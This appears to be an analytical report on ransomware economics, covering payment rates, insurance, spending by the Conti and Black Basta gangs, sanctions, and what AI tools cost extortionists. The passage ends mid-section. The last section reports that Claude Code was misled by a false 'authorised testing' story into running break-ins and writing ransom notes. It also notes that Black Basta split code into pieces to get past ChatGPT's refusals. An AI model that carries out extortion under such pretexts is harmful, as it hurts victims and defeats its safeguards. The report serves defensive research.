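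In the 2023 edition of the British survey, 57 percent of businesses and 43 percent of charities had a rule or policy against paying ransoms, according to KirCCS, the University of Kent's cyber security centre. A firm that kept to such a rule would refuse to pay under all four policies in the table. But nobody knows how many of these organisations would keep to it once attacked and facing a £900,000 loss.

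Mott and colleagues studied what happened when insurers raised their standards. The same seven researchers wrote the paper, which combines the 65 interviews with the views of 31 new people from the workshop, so it isn't an independent check on the RUSI study. They found that the tighter market had improved the security that insurers require, particularly backups and login checks, but had left some organisations unable to buy useful cover. For some, the obstacle was their industry, however good their security. Nurse and colleagues list airlines, schools, hospitals, manufacturers and the public sector among those that may struggle.

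Mott and colleagues note that 43 percent of British businesses had some form of cyber insurance in the 2022 survey, and MacColl reports that only 7 percent had a dedicated policy in 2023. This low coverage limits how much insurers can raise or lower British ransom payments, though large companies are more likely to be insured and can pay the largest ransoms.

Losing cover doesn't necessarily make an organisation less likely to pay. One interviewee in Nurse and colleagues' slides described insurance as "quite a crutch" for county councils and police authorities, which were struggling without it. A council without insurance has no insurer to refund a ransom, but also none to pay for rebuilding its systems. In the example, it would refuse to pay if its backups worked. If they didn't, it would want to pay, and the decision would depend on whether it could find the money.

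## Payment rates and criminal income, 2019 to 2026

Police files and interviews can show how insurance affects individual victims, but the accusation that it funds extortion is about ransomware as a whole. Victims pay far less often than they did in 2019, even though insurers still sell ransom cover. Criminals' total income has held up much better than the payment rate because the ransoms that victims do pay are now much larger.

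### Where the figures come from

Coveware, the firm that negotiated for Lake City, has payment rates going back to 2019, measured as the share of its own clients who paid. Veeam's quarterly report, *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, gives yearly averages of 77 percent for 2019 and 24 percent for 2025. Veeam now owns Coveware and sells backup software, so it benefits from reports that companies are restoring their files and refusing to pay. Veeam warns that the cases are not a representative sample.

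Ransomware gangs' traced income was roughly flat from 2024 to 2025, if the initial counts for each year are compared. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, had linked about $820 million in 2025 payments to the gangs, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Its initial count for 2024 was $813 million. Chainalysis reports an 8 percent fall because it compares the 2025 figure with its updated 2024 total of $892 million. It expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments.

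FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, adds up the ransoms that banks and other financial companies report to it. It has no commercial interest in the figures, but its totals leave out unreported payments. Its figure for 2022 is also unclear. Subtracting 2023 and 2024 from its three-year total of just over $2.1 billion leaves about $270 million, whereas the 77 percent rise in 2023 given in the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) implies about $620 million.

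The premium figures come from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, as reported in Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* and Beinsure's *US Cyber Insurance Market Grows as Large-Business Claim Severity Doubles* (2026).

| Year | Payment rate (Coveware) | Payment rate (Chainalysis) | World ransom income (Chainalysis) | Ransoms in US bank reports (FinCEN) | US cyber premiums (NAIC) |
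|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 70% | – | More than in 2025 | – | – |
| 2021 | 49% | – | More than in 2025 | – | – |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% | – | $270–620 million | – |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% | – | $1.1 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% | $892 million | $734 million | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% | $820 million so far | – | $9.5 billion |
| 2026, first half | 21% | – | – | – | – |

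The two payment rates differ widely. Chainalysis's rates, which Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists by year, are about twice Coveware's until 2024 and then drop by more than half in a single year. Chainalysis links the drop to a 50 percent rise in the number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen data. But its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* quotes an incident response firm that saw several gangs repost old victims or copy each other's. These duplicates would lower the rate even if no more victims refused to pay.

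The median payments differ even more. For 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives FinCEN's median as $155,257, while Chainalysis's was $12,738. Chainalysis probably picks up many small payments that no bank reports.

Premiums are not much use for testing the accusation, because they depend on the price of insurance as well as on how much of it people buy. In 2024, for example, American premiums fell 7 percent while the number of policies barely changed. Premiums also pay for coverage of lawsuits and lost business, as well as ransoms.

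### Fewer payers, larger payments

Multiplying Coveware's payment rate by its average payment gives the average amount gangs collect per case, counting refusals as zero. The figures for early 2024 come from IAPP's *Report shows decreased ransomware payments* (2024), those for the third quarter of 2025 from SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, and the rest from Veeam and Coveware.

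| Quarter | Payment rate | Average payment | Median payment | Income per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 85% | $12,762 | – | $10,800 |
| Q1 2024 | 28% | $381,980 | – | $107,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $140,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $591,988 | $325,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,081 | $300,750 | $156,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | $357,000 |

The payment rate fell by more than three quarters between early 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, but the income per case rose 33-fold. The last row exaggerates the rise. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains that a few very large payments, driven by a campaign against law firms, raised the average while the median halved. Even in the third quarter of 2025, the income per case was eight times its early 2019 level. Gangs have moved to larger victims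 since early 2019, so the same company would not necessarily pay eight times as much now.

A low payment rate can even go with a more profitable campaign. The gang CL0P steals data in bulk by exploiting flaws in widely used software. In 2023 it hit more than 100 organisations through a file-transfer product called GoAnywhere, and close to 20 percent of them paid. Months later it hit more than 2,000 through another product, MOVEit, and only about 2.5 percent paid. That works out at roughly 20 payers the first time and 50 the second. (CL0P's luck then ran out. In 2024 it hit several hundred organisations through a product made by Cleo, and Veeam puts the payment rate at zero.)

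GuidePoint Security, another company that negotiates with attackers, has figures for the third quarter of 2026. In *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, the journalist Hinton (2026) reports the number of cases, the share of clients who paid and the average payment. The other rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 18 | 29 |
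| Share who paid | 50% | Just under 21% |
| Clients who paid | 9 | 6 |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 |
| Total paid | $2.16 million | $1.93 million |
| Income per case | $120,000 | $66,400 |

Total income fell by 11 percent and income per case by 45 percent. But one more payment of average size in 2026 would have brought the total to $2.25 million, a small rise. The evidence for a drop in the payment rate is slightly stronger. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 5 percent of the time.

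Many of GuidePoint's clients have cyber insurance, and its figures show that most clients refuse to pay. But GuidePoint doesn't publish separate payment rates for insured and uninsured clients.

Gangs also made more attempts. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on leak sites that quarter, 75 percent more than a year earlier, and it expects AI agents to bring more attacks on smaller firms. GuidePoint mostly handles severe attacks, so its cases aren't typical. If they were, a 75 percent rise in victims and a 45 percent fall in income per victim would leave total ransom income only about 3 percent lower. The number of attacks is also disputed. *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler counted 3 percent fewer leak-site victims in the year to March 2026 than in the year before.

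### What insurers changed after 2021

After the losses of 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices and imposed sub-limits. Some policies also made victims share the cost of a ransom through coinsurance, in which the policyholder pays a fixed percentage of the loss.

Under an older policy with a high limit, a firm with a $50,000 retention that faced a $1 million ransom would pay $50,000, and the insurer would pay the rest. With 50 percent coinsurance, the firm would also pay half of the remaining $950,000, for a total of $525,000. Like a sub-limit, coinsurance gives the firm a strong reason to bargain or refuse.

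The off-site backups that insurers began to require address the most common reason for paying, since two thirds of decisions to pay among Coveware's clients result from a lack of usable backups. Most of those clients did have backups of some kind, but the backup settings had drifted over the years, or the attackers had quietly changed them and waited for the good copies to expire. These firms could truthfully tell their insurers that they had backups.

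Cowbell is an American company that sells and manages cyber policies on behalf of insurers. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average ransom payment in Cowbell's claims fell by about 44 percent between 2022 and 2025. Cowbell credits better negotiation and claims handling, though it benefits if customers believe that its claims handling saves money. Its claims director also points to customers' response plans and backups.

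### Do insurers deserve the credit?

The timing partly fits the idea that insurers helped lower the payment rate. Coveware's payment rate had its steepest yearly fall in 2021, from 70 to 49 percent, just as insurers were tightening their terms. But it had already fallen in 2020, and it has kept falling while insurance has become cheaper. By early 2026, American cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Cheaper insurance can still come with strict security rules, so falling prices don't rule out insurers as a cause.

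A bigger difficulty is that insurers' terms bind only their policyholders. About a fifth of the victims in the Dutch files had insurance. In a market like that, if every insured victim had paid in 2019 and none had paid in 2026, the payment rate would have dropped by about 20 percentage points, whereas Coveware's rate dropped by 58. Coveware's clients are probably insured more often than Dutch victims, since insurers recommend it, so insurers could account for more of the fall among those clients. But across the whole market, uninsured victims must also have stopped paying, for some other reason.

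The fall in payments has several possible explanations. FinCEN attributes the 2024 drop to police operations against two large gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN*. Chainalysis also mentions better incident response and pressure from regulators. It adds that the break-up of the big gangs has left many small ones, and that at least one of the newer ransomware programs had a flaw that let some victims unlock their files for free.

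It isn't certain that victims whose data was encrypted have become less willing to pay. Sophos (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries commissioned by the security company Sophos, found that 48 percent of these victims paid the ransom, close to the four-year average of about 50 percent. However, *Healthcare Ransom Payments Keep Falling. Downtime Still Drives The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in a yearly survey of only healthcare organisations, the share that paid fell from 51 percent in 2022 to 31 percent in 2026.

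Sophos and Coveware may report different payment rates partly because gangs increasingly steal data without locking anything, and those victims pay less often. But this could explain only part of the gap. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers stole data in 76 percent of Coveware's cases, and 15 percent of the clients who suffered only data theft paid. Even if all 76 percent had been cases of data theft alone, an overall rate of 19 percent would mean that 32 percent of the remaining clients paid, still far below the 2019 rate of 77 percent.

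My guess is that the backup rules helped, especially at companies that had no working backups before an insurer asked for them. Measuring the effect would require separate yearly payment rates for insured and uninsured victims, which none of these series includes.

### How much of the money insurers refund

Market totals can't show what share of ransom income comes from insurers. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026), cyber insurers based in the US took in $7.5 billion in premiums in 2025, and claims came to 53 percent of that, or about $4 billion. This is more than four times the ransom income Chainalysis traced worldwide, so based on these figures, insurers could have refunded every ransom or almost none. The NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) separates policyholders' own losses from other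 people's claims against them, but the first category includes recovery costs and lost business as well as ransoms.

A rough range is possible from the Dutch files, with three assumptions:

- Insured victims pay between 46 and 80 percent of all ransom money. The low figure treats every Dutch payer of unknown insurance status as uninsured, and the high figure treats them all as insured.
- Insurers refund between 50 and 90 percent of what insured victims pay. These are guesses, with the low figure allowing for sub-limits, coinsurance and policies that exclude ransoms.
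- Ransom payments worldwide in 2025 resembled those in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022.

Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives a range of 23 to 72 percent for the share of ransom income that insurers refund. If ransom income for 2025 reaches $900 million, insurers would have refunded roughly $210 million to $650 million.

The last assumption is the weakest. American companies may be more likely than Dutch ones to have insurance, which would raise the share, but sub-limits became more common after 2021, which would lower it. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations that run factories and other physical systems, in which only 23 percent listed an insurance claim among the results of their most significant incident. This is weak evidence for the lower end of the range, because the survey covered all kinds of cyberattacks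 and a quarter of victims could easily account for most of the ransom money.

The refunded share also doesn't measure how much insurance adds to criminals' income. If a firm would pay a $300,000 ransom with or without a policy, the insurer refunds most of the ransom but the gang earns nothing extra.

### Stolen data

Gangs are relying more on data theft, which backups don't help against. The share of Coveware's cases in which attackers locked or disrupted systems fell from 58 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 42 percent in the second. Zscaler found that the ten gangs that leaked the most data took 896 terabytes in the year to March 2026, nearly four times as much as the year before.

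Most victims of pure data theft refuse to pay, and recent cases give them reason to distrust promises of deletion. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue and reportedly received a ransom to delete them. A separate group also had samples of the data and threatened Klue's customers again.

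Data theft can still be very lucrative. In its report on late 2025, Veeam expected more gangs to return to locking files because data theft was putting less pressure on victims to pay. But its report for the second quarter of 2026 attributed the jump in average payments largely to Silent Ransom, a gang that steals confidential files from law firms. Its members phone employees and pretend to be IT support, and some have walked into offices and copied the files in person.

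GuidePoint thinks whether victims pay depends on the type of data stolen. Payments it links to ShinyHunters, a gang that only steals data, average about $600,000 per victim in 2026. GuidePoint has confirmed no payments from the roughly 71 victims CL0P named in a recent theft. CL0P had mostly taken engineering files, which create less regulatory pressure to pay than customers' personal details.

Data theft brings insurers fewer claims for lost business and more for lawsuits, regulators' inquiries and notifying the people affected. Paying the ransom might prevent some of the lawsuits. Suppose an insurer expects $3 million in legal claims if the data is published. If it believes paying cuts the chance of publication from 80 to 40 percent, reimbursing a ransom of less than $1.2 million saves it money. If it believes paying cuts the chance only to 70 percent, the limit falls to $300,000.

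## Conti: how one ransomware group spent its income

Traced payments show roughly how much gangs collect, but not how they spend it. The best record of spending comes from Conti, the Russian-speaking gang whose demands averaged about €6.6 million in the Dutch files. On February 27, 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher began leaking its internal chats, which go back to June 2020. In them, members asked for wages and reimbursement of expenses, and gave bitcoin addresses for payment.

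### Income and payroll

In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) labelled all 666 bitcoin addresses in the chats by purpose and followed the payments on bitcoin's public ledger. Few ransom addresses appear in the chats because Conti negotiated with victims on a separate system. The team worked backwards to find more, looking for money that came from a mainstream exchange or from one large unidentified cluster of addresses, was split at once by a round percentage (as a gang and its affiliate would split a ransom), and later reached an address in the chats.

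| | Amount | Share of traced ransoms |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms traced to Conti | $77.9 million | 100% |
| Salaries | $21.9 million | 28% |
| Addresses used for both salaries and expenses | $5.4 million | 7% |
| Tools, services and other expenses | $3.8 million | 5% |
| Total spending | $31.2 million | 40% |

Affiliates took most of each shared ransom, so the remaining 60 percent wasn't all profit for Conti's leaders. Conti's cut was most often 20 percent. If it kept 20 percent of the $57.4 million the team identified through splitting, and all of the other $20.5 million, it received about $32 million, barely more than it spent. But the tracing missed a lot of income. Chainalysis counted at least $180 million in ransoms for Conti in 2021 alone, and a 20 percent cut of that would be $36 million.

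There is also reason to doubt the salary figure. A manager called Mango once listed monthly pay for the teams under him that totaled $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. The main team of 52 received $97,447, 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to find weaknesses, received $23,347, and three other teams received the rest. Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site that went through the chats day by day, likewise found that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, although some coders made $5,000 to $10,000. Conti had 62 employees in mid-July 2021 and 87 on the payroll by the end of the month.

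The $21.9 million in "salary" payments averages about $1.1 million a month over the 20 months of chats, enough for some 600 people at the average pay on Mango's teams. Conti had far fewer members. Mango didn't run the whole gang, so pay elsewhere may have differed, but much of the "salary" money was probably profits taken by leaders, or money that reached members' wallets from other sources. The manager Tramp received at least $1.2 million, more than 50 years' pay for an average member of Mango's teams.

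The security company BreachQuest's estimate is much lower because it counted only wallets tied to the organisation's spending. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year* reports it as $6 million from January 2021 to February 2022. Per year, the two estimates of spending are about $5 million and $19 million, or 3 and 10 percent of the $180 million in ransoms. They are 14 and 52 percent of a 20 percent cut of those ransoms.

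So Conti did reinvest, but the chats can't say precisely how much, and they cover one unusually large gang.

### What the money bought

Most of the wages paid for routine work. Conti had departments for coding, testing, servers, reverse engineering and hacking, and its staff worked staggered shifts so that somebody was always on duty. Testers checked the malware about every four hours, whenever Microsoft updated Windows' built-in antivirus program. This testing was closer to maintenance than to investment in something new, because without it the existing malware would soon have become easier to detect.

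Other spending did make Conti more capable. A later Krebs on Security article on the chats (2022) describes the gang's months-long effort to get a licence for Cobalt Strike, a commercial network-testing tool that its maker sells only to approved customers. Conti paid $60,000, half for the licence and half to a legitimate company that bought it on the gang's behalf. It also spent several thousand dollars a month on security products to test its malware against, and thousands more on recruitment sites. In July 2021 its leader, Stern, told the reverse engineers to start studying Windows 11 before its release.

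Conti got much of its access to victims through Trickbot and Emotet, two criminal networks of infected computers. On an average day, Conti could choose from tens of thousands of hacked machines. Gray and colleagues don't separate purchases of access from Conti's other expenses, so the amount it spent on access is unknown.

Conti's own start is the clearest case of ransoms funding later crime. Its operators had previously run the Ryuk ransomware, and Gray and colleagues traced leftover Ryuk money into Conti's wallets. Ryuk hit Lake City in 2019, so some of the money from the city's insurers could have ended up paying Conti's staff, though this is a guess about one payment among many.

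But a financing effect requires a shortage of money, and Conti's everyday shortages look more like the result of bad management. In March 2021 the fund for servers, domain names and software licences was $1,240 short. Another time, someone forgot to renew a domain, and the gang probably lost control of infected computers as a result. Yet Conti had the money to start developing its own cryptocurrency.

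Conti spent its money mostly on hiring more people to run familiar attacks. Meurs and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that most attacks still begin with stolen login details, and that the growth in payments doesn't come from innovative methods.

### What Conti thought about insurance

Conti's members liked insured victims, with some reservations. Krebs on Security found that these victims usually paid with little haggling, but that insurers seemed to limit how much the gang could demand. "They have a coverage budget," a manager called Revers wrote in September 2021. "We just take it and that's it."

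The gang also looked for evidence that its victims were insured. One member asked for subscriptions to two business databases, partly because they show how much insurance a company has. In one negotiation, a negotiator who was supposed to be working for the victim told Conti that the company would pay no more than $1 million, but suggested checking the stolen documents for insurance and bank statements that the gang could use to bargain for more.

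This is direct evidence of price discrimination, and it fits the Dutch finding that insured victims pay more. Krebs's impression that insured victims usually pay is weaker evidence, since the Dutch studies found no effect of insurance on the payment rate after controlling for other factors. Conti members may have remembered the easy cases.

Conti could probably have kept up its spending without insured ransoms. If insurance caused the whole gap in the Dutch records, removing it would cut ransom income by about 45 percent. Conti's $180 million would fall to $99 million, and a 20 percent share of that is about $20 million. This would cover BreachQuest's $5 million a year four times over, but only just cover the $19 million implied by Gray and colleagues. Since the higher figure probably includes profits for the leaders, the loss would have reduced those profits before it affected the testers.

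### Black Basta and LockBit

Conti's chats end nine months before ChatGPT's release, so any record of spending on AI has to come from later gangs. In February 2025 an anonymous Telegram user leaked more than 200,000 Black Basta messages dated September 2023 to September 2024. Black Basta's leader was Tramp, according to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*.

Black Basta spent its money much as Conti had. It ran two offices in Moscow, where the kitchens cost about $2,000 a week. It rented IcedID, a program for getting into victims' computers, for $4,000 a month. The developer of a rival program, DarkGate, asked for $1 million for a year's exclusive use. (Security Affairs mentions an offer of $84,000 a month, probably the same one.) One of Black Basta's coders had spent two years building an in-house replacement for Cobalt Strike.

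Tramp bought ChatGPT accounts from an online marketplace and shared the logins with other members of the gang, who used them to write official-looking letters in English, debug code and collect victims' contact details. When antivirus programs began to detect some of the gang's tools, Tramp told a coder to use ChatGPT to rewrite them in another programming language, and to paste in the code in pieces if it refused.

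Trellix gives no prices for the accounts, but ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions then cost tens of dollars a month. A gang that could consider spending $84,000 a month on one program didn't need insured ransoms to afford the accounts. The rewritten malware could still have been worth far more to the gang than the accounts cost.

The LockBit leak of May 2025 is less useful here because it has no payroll or expense records, so it can't show whether LockBit paid for AI. Someone broke into the gang's control panel and published a database of affiliates, victims, negotiations and payment addresses covering December 2024 to April 2025. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) followed ransoms from the database and saw a small part of each go straight to long-lived addresses. They presume that the group kept this part as profit and to fund its operations, but the payments don't show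 how much went to each.

### When paying Conti became a sanctions risk

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti declared its "full support of Russian government". It softened the statement within hours, but the leaked chats then showed signs of links to the FSB, a Russian intelligence service already under US sanctions. That May, ProPublica reported that the Treasury had not sanctioned Conti by name, but a ransom paid to Conti might now count as a payment to the FSB.

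Lawyers and negotiators told ProPublica that most victims stopped paying Conti. Coveware kept negotiating with the group to give its clients time to prepare, but stopped sending it money. Cypfer, a Canadian intermediary, continued to pay on behalf of about a dozen victims, more than a third of them American. Its chief executive believed that a group is either on the sanctions list or not.

About 70 percent of the ransoms that Gray and colleagues traced to Conti and Ryuk came from one unidentified cluster of addresses, which they think a negotiating or incident response firm may have used for many victims. If so, that firm could have stopped much of Conti's income by refusing to handle the payments.

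Conti shut down its negotiation site on May 19, Bogusalvskiy and Kremez (2022) reported in *DisCONTInued*, written for the security company AdvIntel. They blamed Conti's declaration of support for Russia. According to IT World Canada's summary of their report, the group had received almost no ransoms since the declaration.

The declaration can't be the whole explanation. The Intercept (2022) found that on February 21, three days before the invasion, Conti had told its employees that the boss had gone into hiding and that there wasn't enough money to pay everyone's salaries. It asked them to take two or three months off. A gang that collected $180 million in ransoms the year before should have been able to pay them, unless its leaders had taken most of the profits or the missing boss controlled the money. Conti was already in trouble, and the sanctions risk probably ended it.

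Conti's people kept working in ransomware. Tramp ran one offshoot, Black Basta, and Tinker, a former Conti negotiator, worked for another, BlackSuit. Affiliates moved to ransomware whose victims were more likely to pay, according to a Chainalysis report reproduced by ccinfo.nl.

Chainalysis's worldwide total for ransom payments fell from $766 million in 2021 to $457 million in 2022, as The Record's *Ransomware revenue fell by $300 million in 2022* reported. (Both were early figures, and Chainalysis has since raised the one for 2021.) The drop had several causes, and by 2023 the total was above $1 billion. In a text reprinted as Proteus Cyber's *Ransomware Hit 1 Billion in 2023*, Chainalysis says that the new brands of former Conti members had made victims more willing to pay.

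Still, the experience changed how some of these criminals behaved. In 2024 Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American hospital group. Trellix reports that Tramp and Tinker recalled how sanctions had kept Conti's victims from paying in 2022 and wanted to avoid a repeat. They decided to hand over the decryption key for free but still planned to demand money for the stolen patient data. The key didn't work properly, and Tramp started looking for a new name for the gang.

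### How sanctions bind the insurer

Insurers can share the liability for a ransom that breaks sanctions, but the Treasury said in a 2021 warning that it might be more lenient with those who quickly report an attack and payment. A lawyer who works with victims told ProPublica that many insurers then began asking policyholders for proof that they had told the FBI. The insurers that lawyer dealt with also gave a lot of weight to the decisions of intermediaries such as Coveware.

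In the earlier example of a firm facing a £500,000 ransom, a policy covering both the ransom and recovery left the firm owing £50,000 whether it paid or refused. If the insurer suspects that a sanctioned group is behind the attack, it can't reimburse the ransom, but it can still cover repairs and lost business because that money doesn't go to the criminals. Paying the ransom would then cost the firm £500,000, while refusing would still cost £50,000. Sanctions on a gang therefore affect its victims' costs in the same way that removing ransom cover would affect all victims' costs, and they add a legal risk for firms that pay with their own money.

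The weakness is still that identifying the attacker involves guesswork. The United States and Britain sanctioned seven members of Trickbot by name in February 2023, including several who also appear in Conti's chats, but Conti had closed nine months earlier.

### LockBit after the 2024 takedown

Police went further against LockBit, which carried out 25 to 33 percent of all ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro. In February 2024, in an international operation called Cronos, police seized 34 servers, 200 cryptocurrency accounts and 1,000 decryption keys, and arrested two affiliates. In May the authorities identified Dmitry Khoroshev as the gang's administrator and sanctioned him.

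The sanctions on Khoroshev, LockBit's administrator, are harder to get around than the suspicion about Conti. LockBit's affiliates collect the ransom, but they can't unlock the victim's files until they send him a 20 percent commission. Part of any payment for a LockBit decryption key therefore goes to a sanctioned person.

LockBit's income fell by almost 80 percent, according to Chainalysis figures cited by Castaño and colleagues. Using the leaked panel, Gray, Manatova and colleagues found in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* that 18 victims of LockBit's new version paid in a little over four months. These victims paid only about $2.46 million in total, including a single ransom of roughly $2 million. The payment rate was 11.5 percent, compared with 54 percent for the previous version.

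The takedown probably didn't cause all of that drop, because Coveware's payment rate was falling too, though much more slowly. The panel also belonged to an entry-level programme that anyone could join for $777, and 62 of its 75 users were labelled "newbie". LockBit's administrator claimed the leak had missed the important part of the business. But the response firm Arete saw no attacks with this version in 2025, which suggests there wasn't much more to find.

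LockBit released another version in September 2025, 19 months after the takedown, and its volume recovered for a while. In the first quarter of 2026 it listed 163 victims, about 54 a month, making it the fourth most active gang, according to VPN Central's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock*. In the 30 days to November 16, 2026, it listed only 15, according to Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware*. Leak sites mostly name victims who haven't paid, so neither count is much of a guide to income. The security company Vali Cyber wrote in June 2026 that the sanctions on Khoroshev were still deterring payments.

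The operation did less to reduce affiliates' savings. In April 2025 some of them were still moving ransoms from before the new panel existed. Gray and colleagues found in the LockBit data that one affiliate sent about $265,000 through four exchanges. An affiliate with that much saved could buy AI tools without collecting another ransom.

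## Extortion with AI in 2025 and 2026: what the tools cost

A LockBit affiliate with $265,000 saved can afford AI tools that cost thousands of dollars, but not millions. Three recent cases give an idea of the price. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's AI model, Claude, to steal data and demand money for it. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, describes an attack carried out almost entirely by an AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps. *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In* (Hinton, 2026) reports on n0n, a ransomware group whose working files the security company SOCRadar found on an open server.

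| Case | Spending on AI | Human role | Demands | Confirmed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Not published | One person directed the AI | $75,000 to $500,000 per victim, occasionally more | None |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Unknown, possibly close to zero | Disputed | Not published | None |
| n0n, 2026 | $7,216 | A person directed the AI throughout | $283.7 million from 93 listed victims | None |

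With no confirmed payments, these cases are better evidence about what AI-assisted extortion costs than about what it earns.

### One person with a coding agent

The criminal in Anthropic's case used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In one month the campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files.

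Besides helping with the break-ins, Claude analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that included figures from those records. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals.

The person chose the goal and wrote standing instructions, including a false story about authorised security tests. Within those instructions, Claude made many decisions, such as which data to take. Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a criminal team. If so, that operator needs much less money than Conti, which paid 81 people a total of about $146,000 a month.

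Anthropic doesn't say what the criminal spent or whether any victim paid. Its most expensive subscription for individuals cost $200 a month at the time. The smallest ransom demand, $75,000, would have covered ten of those subscriptions for about three years.

### An attack with no key to sell

Sysdig published its case on July 1, 2026, and considers it the first documented ransomware attack that an AI model carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a known software flaw, reached a company's database server and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It took more than 600 separate actions. When one step failed, it found and fixed the mistake in 31 seconds.

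Then it left a ransom note, but paying would have been useless because the agent had displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. It also deleted whole databases, and although it stated that it had copies, Clark found no evidence of any. The bitcoin address in the note may not have belonged to the attacker. It is a standard example in bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't tell who controls it.

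Hawley (2026), in *Viewpoint*, suspects that the missing parts were left out on purpose, and compares the attack to NotPetya, in which a state disguised sabotage with a ransom demand in 2017. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, gives a simpler explanation from Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who says that a person was still directing the model and wasn't very skilled. Clark's account is consistent with this. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password, which someone may have supplied, since Sysdig doesn't know where it came from.

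Clark puts the attacker's cost at "close to zero" if the agent ran on stolen access to a commercial AI service. The agent searched its first victim's server for keys to such services, but nobody has established who paid for the agent. If the access was stolen, someone else was billed for it, so the attacker needed no ransom income to buy it.

More attacks like this could reduce ransom income, since victims who doubt that a key exists have less reason to pay for one. Insured victims may be better protected, because an incident response firm would probably ask the attacker to unlock a sample file first. But the attackers may not repeat the mistake. The security company ZeroFox says they have shown that they can improve their tools every three weeks.

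### The n0n accounts

n0n is the only one of the three cases with an AI bill. SOCRadar copied the contents of the server on September 25 and 26, 2026. The 1,719 files included 829 attack scripts and linked the operator to at least 23 organisations in 14 countries. An AI coding agent had written and corrected hundreds of the scripts, but SOCRadar found no fully autonomous attack system. In every break-in it could trace, the attackers had used a weak or stolen password.

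The operator had set up the agent with 154 models from seven providers. Spending on these services passed $7,216 by October 22, and most of it went to models without safety limits. An average member of Mango's teams at Conti earned about that much in four months. The whole group may have spent more, because n0n's activity extends well beyond this server.

By October 19, n0n's leak site listed 93 victims and demands totaling $283.7 million. That total is misleading because $275.8 million of it came from one batch of 38 shipping, port and logistics companies, while the rest of the listings came to only $7.9 million. SOCRadar linked at least 21 of the 38 to customers of one software provider. The link is unverified, but n0n may have broken into the provider and sent demands to its customers. None of the 38 was marked as settled by the deadline.

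SOCRadar checked 55 of the group's ransom addresses and found no transactions as of October 16. Hinton checked them again on October 28 and also found none. n0n marks five entries on its site as paid, although one of them looks like an internal test. The group gives each victim a separate address and SOCRadar didn't have them all, so a few victims may have paid without anyone noticing.

The group's terms probably don't help it get paid. At one stage victims had to pay 10 percent of the ransom just to start negotiating, and in October n0n stopped negotiating. IntelFusions' *Extortion crew N0n unmasks unpaid victims after three days* (2026) reports that the group first lists a victim anonymously and then, usually three days later, publishes the victim's name with the label "NOT PAID". By then, a company with a cyber policy might barely have hired a negotiator, let alone obtained its insurer's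 written consent.

n0n has kept growing anyway. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : n0n, cette nouvelle enseigne prolifique à qui très peu disent oui*, counts about 340 claimed victims by early December, 180 of them in November alone, and reports that very few agree to pay. These are the criminals' own claims, and some may be false. But if they are even roughly right, n0n expanded without any confirmed ransom to reinvest. Its members may have had savings from earlier crimes, though with an AI bill this small they wouldn't have needed much.

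### How many AI bills one ransom covers

Clients of the negotiating firm GuidePoint who paid ransoms in the third quarter of 2026 paid an average of $321,000, about 44 times n0n's AI bill. The average is from a small sample of severe attacks, so the table also shows some lower figures.
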